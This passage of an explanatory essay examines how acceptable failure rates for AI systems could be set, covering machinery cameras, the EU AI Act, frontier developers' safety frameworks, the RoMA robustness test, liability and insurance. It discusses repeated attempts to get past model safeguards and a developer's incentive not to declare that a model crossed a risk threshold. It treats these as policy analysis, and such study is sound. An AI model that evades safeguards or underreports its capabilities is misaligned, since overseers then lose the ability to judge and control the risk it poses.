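The workshop can avoid most of these problems by leaving the safety function to conventional technology, which TR 5469 also covers. A safety laser scanner measures distances and stops the blade when anything enters the zone. Manufacturers have sold certified scanners for many years, and engineers can calculate their failure rates. The camera can then slow the saw as people approach, so the scanner seldom has to stop it abruptly. If the scanner and the stop circuit meet the limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour on their own, the camera could miss one person in ten and the safety function would still meet the limit.

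The drawback is lost production, because the scanner can't tell a person from a pallet. If 190 pallets pass through the zone each day and each stop lasts 30 seconds, the workshop loses 95 minutes a day. The owner will soon want the camera to override the scanner whenever it recognises a pallet. But that would make the camera part of the safety function again, because the blade would keep running if the camera mistook a person for a pallet. The same limit of one person in ten million would apply to such mistakes.

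Conventional technology is less help for the forklift. If a scanner's range were long enough to stop the forklift from full speed, the forklift would brake for every shelf and box in the aisle. The warehouse can make forklifts drive slowly enough for a shorter scanning range, keep people out of the aisles, or treat the camera as an extra that doesn't count in the safety calculation. For now, these are the options a careful manufacturer can defend. They limit how much a company gains from buying the camera, which helps explain why manufacturers want a recognised way to give trained models a safety role.

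### The argument over open wording

The main defence of "appropriate" is that the Act covers too many uses for one number. The saw's camera may miss one person in ten million, a rate far lower than melanoma software could be expected to achieve. EU lawmakers also wanted the text to remain valid as technology changed. An error rate that was ambitious for image recognition when they adopted the Act in 2024 might be too lax by 2030, and amending an EU regulation can take years.

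Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, however, worry that companies will settle for superficial evaluations, comparing models on a test set and paying little attention to the harm that errors cause in use. Suppose two companies make the saw's camera. One reports that its model finds 99.7% of the people in a public collection of images, more than three rival models do. The other starts from 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, calculates a limit of one miss in 17 million, admits that its tests support only one in 100,000, and adds a laser scanner. Both have named a metric, justified it and reported a result, so an assessor using a checklist might pass both, although only the second has shown that the saw is safe.

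Wolny and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation explains why a product that meets all the listed requirements should be safe. They suggest that manufacturers provide this explanation in a safety case, which would require the first maker to explain how its 99.7% relates to the danger at the saw. They concede that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, that machine builders rarely write them, and that no detailed example for AI in machinery is available yet.

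Other critics think the Act already demands too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only postponed the problem. An open threshold can add to that burden, because a company that doesn't know what an authority will accept may spend heavily on tests and lawyers to be sure. A small company could well prefer a fixed threshold, even a strict one.

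The open wording does little harm where another rule supplies the limit, as it does for the saw, provided that inspectors know how to do the calculation. No such rule exists for melanoma software or a program that ranks job applicants, so the provider's own threshold may be the only one. Proposals for a public limit on failures aim to fill this gap. Without one, companies may end up copying each other, as they do with the FDA's performance goals. But the FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, whereas a provider under the AI Act has to show the technical documentation containing its reasons only to the authorities. Competitors can learn the product's accuracy from the instructions for use, but not why the provider thought it was enough.

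## Who should choose the number

Tests can show that melanoma software misses one cancer in ten, but not whether that is acceptable. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) therefore want a public authority to set the acceptable failure rate before anyone tests a system. Under the AI Act, the company that sells the system usually sets that rate. A standards committee, a regulator, a legislature or a panel of citizens could do so instead.

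Setting a reliability target involves judging how much harm is acceptable and working out what failure rate this implies for a component. Different people can do these two tasks. In aviation, the authority decides how much harm is acceptable, and the manufacturer does most of the work of deriving failure rates for components.

| Who chooses | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Conflict of interest | Speed |
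|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and the cost of improving it | The people at risk did not choose it | Pays for a stricter limit, while others suffer most of the harm | Weeks |
| Standards body | Engineers from many companies | Published procedures, but few members speak for users or victims | Industry employs many of the members | Years |
| Regulator | Can demand data from every applicant | Acts under a law and answers to courts | May grow close to industry, or fear blame for approvals | Months or years |
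| Legislature | Little technical knowledge | Voters elect it | Lobbying | Years, and slow to revise |
| Citizens' panel | Depends on what experts tell it | Resembles the public if organisers choose members well, but has no legal power | Small, though the organisers choose the experts | Months |

### Developers and standards bodies

Suppose that raising a melanoma program's sensitivity from 90% to 93% would delay its launch by six months and cost €3 million in sales. The company would lose the money, but patients would suffer from the cancers missed at 90%. Defenders of developer choice reply that unreliable products lead to lost customers and lawsuits. This argument works well for saws, because their injuries are obvious, but it is weaker for melanoma software, because a patient who falls ill a year later may never learn that a program had cleared the mole.

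A standards committee can keep companies from gaining an advantage by accepting more failures, since the same limit applies to all of them. But most committee members come from industry, partly because patients' groups can seldom afford to send someone to meetings for years. Committees can publish drafts for comment, but this helps only if people outside industry have time to read them.

Levy and Perl propose that a public process set the acceptable failure rate, and that organisations such as IEEE, ISO and EUROCAE only turn it into technical requirements. This seems a better use of these organisations, because engineers are well placed to define what counts as a trial or a miss but have no special claim to decide how many missed cancers are tolerable.

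### Regulators, legislatures and the public

A regulator can compare confidential data from every applicant, but it may have too few experts to challenge any one of them. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules for general-purpose models urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. Regulators also have an incentive to be cautious, because an official who approves a dangerous device can expect an inquiry, while one who delays a useful device rarely hears from the patients it would have helped. However, a regulator can publish its reasons, and courts can overrule it. It also doesn't need to understand a neural network to decide how many injuries a fleet of vehicles may cause.

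Legislators have the best claim to make value judgements for everyone, but they cannot debate every product. They tend to specify how severe a harm must be but not what probability of it is acceptable. For example, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A legislature can leave the probability to a regulator, which avoids fixing a technical figure in law but also passes on much of the hard decision.

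Levy and Perl call for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates. They think this is especially necessary where AI takes over tasks that used to rely on human instinct, such as emergency response, because these tasks have no accident record or social consensus to draw on. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to consult the public through panels of different interest groups. One worry is that people judge risks badly. For example, most drivers think they are better than average.

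Panel members, unlike survey respondents, can hear evidence and argue before they answer. Organisers can also ask them about consequences instead of statistics. In the earlier melanoma example, the lower cut-off found 60 more cancers but produced 4,491 more false alarms. A panel could discuss whether finding one more cancer is worth about 75 unnecessary referrals without understanding F1 scores. A regulator could then base its limit on the panel's answer and explain any departure from it.

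### General-purpose models and capability thresholds

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models already choose their own limits. Twelve have published safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards.

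Ziosi and colleagues explain that capabilities serve here as a proxy for risk. They are easier to measure because a company can test them before releasing a model. To estimate a rate of harm, the company would also need to know who will misuse the model and how often they will succeed, and there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to learn from.

Deliberate misuse also makes a failure rate harder to interpret. If each attempt to get around a model's safeguards independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike pressure in a reactor, an attacker can keep trying until the safeguards fail, and can then share the successful method with others. The hours of expert work needed to defeat the safeguards may therefore be a more useful measure than the share of attempts that succeed.

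The same capability can be more dangerous one year than the next, depending on how many people want to misuse it and what else they can buy. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a threshold based only on capability ignores these factors, which makes it hard to justify how strong the safeguards should be. Such a threshold also works poorly for some harms, including violations of fundamental rights, because capability tests may not reveal them.

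### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes how providers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. For each major risk, a company that signs the code must normally define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The company must then explain why staying within its criteria makes the risk acceptable.

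The company must also add a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that testers failed to bring out everything a model can do. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and better prompting has raised past scores by up to 10 percentage points. A sensible company would act at 40%. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it must not proceed until it has reassessed the model after adding safeguards, restricting access or taking other measures.

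The company still chooses how much risk to accept. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that the company must do so in advance, so that it cannot adjust its tolerance just before a release. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the code also improves on earlier practice by requiring companies to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. Companies have typically compared test results with capability thresholds without estimating the actual risk.

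The code lets a company give that estimate in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of a number, so one company could call a risk of one in 100 unlikely while another reserves the word for one in 10,000. A company can also revise its framework between releases if it records how and why and gives the EU's AI Office the new version. The strength of the advance commitment therefore depends on the AI Office's willingness to question such changes.

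### What the companies have written

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability or documented how it had set its tolerance.

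Two companies put numbers on the severity of harm, but neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a threshold of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

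The scores are based on what companies have published rather than what they do, so a company with good unpublished practices would score too low, and one that broke its promises would score too high. The researchers work at SaferAI, which developed the benchmark and helped write one of the twelve frameworks. But anyone can check whether a framework contains a probability, so the finding on risk tolerance depends less on the researchers' judgement than the percentage scores do.

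Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first, on the grounds that its own model would then add little risk. Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparisons with a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk, much as the standard for medical devices can gradually fall when each device is compared only with its predecessor.

Anthropic has since rewritten the framework that scored highest. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still uses capability thresholds. At most of them, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. Its few numbers, such as a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, describe what a model can do, not how often harm may occur. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which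 tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe a problem with the previous policy that applies generally when developers set their own targets. Reaching a threshold could require expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. The new policy drops the commitment to pause and adds regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund prefer this to a promise that the company would not have kept, although they note that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress.

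Anthropic, itself a developer, says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also argues that one company cannot keep total risk low unless its competitors act too. A company that set a strict limit alone could lose business to a less careful one, which is a good reason for an outside body to set the limit for everyone.

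### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes making thresholds more quantitative with Bayesian networks, diagrams that break a risk into linked steps and give each step a probability that depends on the steps before it.

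Suppose that 100 groups a year try to use a model to shut down a hospital network. Safeguards stop 95 of them, and one in 50 of the rest succeeds. The expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1 per year,

or one every ten years. A regulator could compare this with a limit, and anyone who disagreed could say which of the three inputs was wrong. New evidence, such as a test in which safeguards stopped only 80% of attempts, would change the result in a predictable way.

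The case against such limits is that their inputs are often little better than guesses. If experts put the success rate of the remaining groups anywhere between one in 500 and one in five, the result ranges from one attack in 100 years to one a year. A limit of one in 20 years lies in the middle of that range, so a company could pass by choosing experts who give low estimates. Companies would also get little feedback on their estimates, because the worst events are rare.

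This objection is strong against using the final figure as the only test for release, but weaker against limits on the steps that people can measure, such as how long a skilled team needs to defeat the safeguards. A rough model of the whole risk can still show which of those steps should have the strictest limit.

### A public limit and a statistical test

Levy and Perl address narrower systems, such as an automatic emergency brake with a trained vision model. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability (δ) and the range of input changes (ε) that the system must tolerate. For a brake, ε might cover sun glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. The developer then tests statistically whether the failure rate stays below δ. Levy and Perl compare this with a speed limit, which reflects the level of accidents that society accepts in return for being able to travel.

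They also give aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ too much credit by presenting it as the result of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. The limit began as a rough estimate for Concorde. A public authority could similarly begin with an imperfect figure for AI, provided it collected accident data and revised the figure when necessary.

The authority can divide the limit among conditions, weighting each by how often it occurs. With an invented limit of 10⁻⁴, the calculation might look like this.

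| Condition | Share of driving time | Failure probability in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1% | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Scratched lens | 0.1% | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Electronic noise | 100% | 0.00004 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |

The brake passes narrowly. An advantage of this step is that the developer can see which condition to work on.

### How the RoMA test works

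The test, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), needs only the model's outputs. The tester starts with one picture of a pedestrian that the model classifies correctly.

1. Create many copies of the picture with random changes no larger than ε allows.
2. Run the model on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using a procedure called the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, rescale them with a mathematical transformation (Box–Cox) and check again.
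4. Use the fitted normal curve to calculate how often the score for a wrong answer would exceed a chosen cut-off, which counts as a failure.

Suppose a tester runs a system on 1,000 copies of a picture and none fails. The wrong-answer scores have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the cut-off for failure is 0.50. The cut-off is six standard deviations above the mean, so the tester can use the normal curve to estimate a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, from only 1,000 copies.

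That result depends nearly entirely on the assumption that the scores follow a normal curve. If one copy in 10,000 produced a strange reflection that caused a wrong answer, a sample of 1,000 copies would include no such case about 90% of the time. The scores in that sample could pass the Anderson–Darling test, and the estimate would be 100,000 times too low. The sensor specification for industrial machinery has the same weakness.

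Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates agreed well with the true values where researchers could check them. On small collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, its results were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often failed the normality check even after rescaling. In two cases, the estimated share of altered inputs handled correctly was still close to the true share (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). An error of 0.17 percentage points is small when about 5% of inputs fail, but it would be 17 times the permitted failure rate if the limit were one in 10,000.

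When the normality check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε to a range where the scores do follow a normal curve, or counting failures exhaustively, which is feasible only for small problems. A tester who narrows the range must state on the certificate which conditions it no longer covers. An authority should be wary of this option, because the system will still encounter excluded conditions, such as rain and glare, just as often.

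To cover a whole category such as pedestrians, an extended version called gRoMA repeats the test on many randomly chosen pictures and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for error. With 10,000 pictures and 99% confidence, that margin is about 1.6 percentage points. Levy and Perl use 10⁻⁹ per hour as the limit in their braking example. Even if an hourly limit could apply directly to single pictures, a margin that small would require

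ln(2 / 0.01) ÷ (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

This would take about 84,000 years at a million pictures a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, but at this limit it makes certification impossible. Their braking example illustrates the procedure and has no measured results.

### Stable answers and correct answers

RoMA measures how often small random changes to a picture turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. It tests only pictures the model gets right. Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 50, and small changes almost never affect its answers for the other 49. Its RoMA failure rate might be one in a million, but its failure rate in use would be at least 2%.

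The test also doesn't cover deliberate attacks or situations outside the agreed range. For these, Levy and Perl want a separate monitor that makes the vehicle stop safely. Real disturbances, such as the low sun in the airport example, may also not resemble random ones.

An authority could still reasonably set the limit, because the two stages are separable. It could publish a failure probability and then require a count of failures on random samples from actual use. RoMA would remain useful as an extra check for models that are right only by a narrow margin. At strict limits, the developer would still face the enormous testing times described earlier, whichever authority set the limit.

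### Liability when no figure exists

If nobody has published a limit, a court may have to judge a company's choice after someone has been hurt. In a negligence case, the court decides whether the company took reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this test as a formula in 1947, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent.

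Suppose better training data for a forklift's camera would cost $50,000 and reduce the chance of a serious accident over the fleet's life from 3% to 1%. If such an accident costs $4 million, the expected saving is 0.02 × $4 million = $80,000, so the company should buy the data. The formula doesn't specify a failure rate, but a company that followed it would keep improving the camera until the next improvement cost more than it saved.

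A company can be held liable even if it follows the usual practice in its industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners at the time did not supply radios. Likewise, a company whose camera misses as many people as its competitors' cameras could lose in court if a better one was affordable.

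Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This test is hard to apply to a trained model, because software that finds 95% of melanomas will miss some even when it works as intended. A court might look at the accuracy stated in the instructions for use, which gives the company a reason to state a cautious figure.

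Liability can also discourage companies from writing down a target at all. In 1978, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, after hearing evidence that the company had weighed the cost of safer fuel tanks against injuries. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. A developer who records that it accepts one death in ten million hours may fear that a jury would react the same way. Stelling and colleagues recognise that detailed commitments may create legal exposure, but regard this as part of the accountability that frameworks should provide.

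Lawsuits are least effective against the largest harms. If a company worth $50 billion caused $500 billion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Its owners therefore have little financial reason to prevent damage beyond what the company could pay for.

### Insurance

An insurer turns the expected cost of claims into a price before anyone is hurt. If an automated vehicle runs 3,000 hours a year and each serious failure costs $2 million, the expected claims are $6,000 a year at 10⁻⁶ failures per hour and $600 at 10⁻⁷. If premiums reflected that difference, the safer system would save a fleet of 10,000 vehicles $54 million a year. An insurer could also require tests or limit where the vehicles operate.

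Insurers need claims data to set premiums, so they can influence the failure rate of a common product more than that of a new one. In Britain, a 2018 law requires the insurer of a self-driving vehicle to compensate victims and lets it recover the money from the manufacturer afterwards. This gives insurers a reason to find out who makes unreliable vehicles. For a catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model, insurers have no record of claims and would probably cap what they pay. They also price only the harm that someone can claim for. If most patients never discover that software missed their cancer, the premium will be too low to encourage a better program.

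### Protection for meeting a published target

A company that meets a published target might reasonably expect protection from lawsuits. With that protection, it would know in advance what it had to achieve, and it could measure failures openly without creating evidence against itself. But full protection would remove much of the reason to go beyond the target. ALARP is meant to correct this weakness of fixed limits.

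American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence in a company's favour but not as a complete defence. Medical devices are a partial exception. In 2008 the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over devices that had passed the FDA's full premarket approval. In 1996 it had allowed claims over a device the FDA had cleared as equivalent to an earlier one, because that review did not set safety requirements in the same way.

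Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage that occurred, but meeting the requirement gives no general immunity. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the EU code for general-purpose models is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act. In California, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives developers a reason to make vague promises unless the regulator insists on specific ones.

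A sensible compromise would protect companies that honestly meet a target from fines and punitive damages, but still require them to compensate the people their systems hurt. Suppose a target allows one miss in 1,000 and the system handles 5 million demands a year. The regulator has accepted 5,000 misses a year. The people hurt by those misses did not agree to bear the harm for everyone else, and having to compensate them would give the company a reason to keep making cheap improvements.

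This could, however, penalise products that reduce harm overall. A dermatologist who misses a melanoma normally pays damages only if they were careless. A company that had to pay for every miss might withdraw software that finds more cancers than dermatologists do. The United States faced a similar problem with childhood vaccines and in 1986 created a compensation fund, financed by a small tax on each dose. A levy on each scan could compensate patients, with a higher rate for software that misses more cancers.
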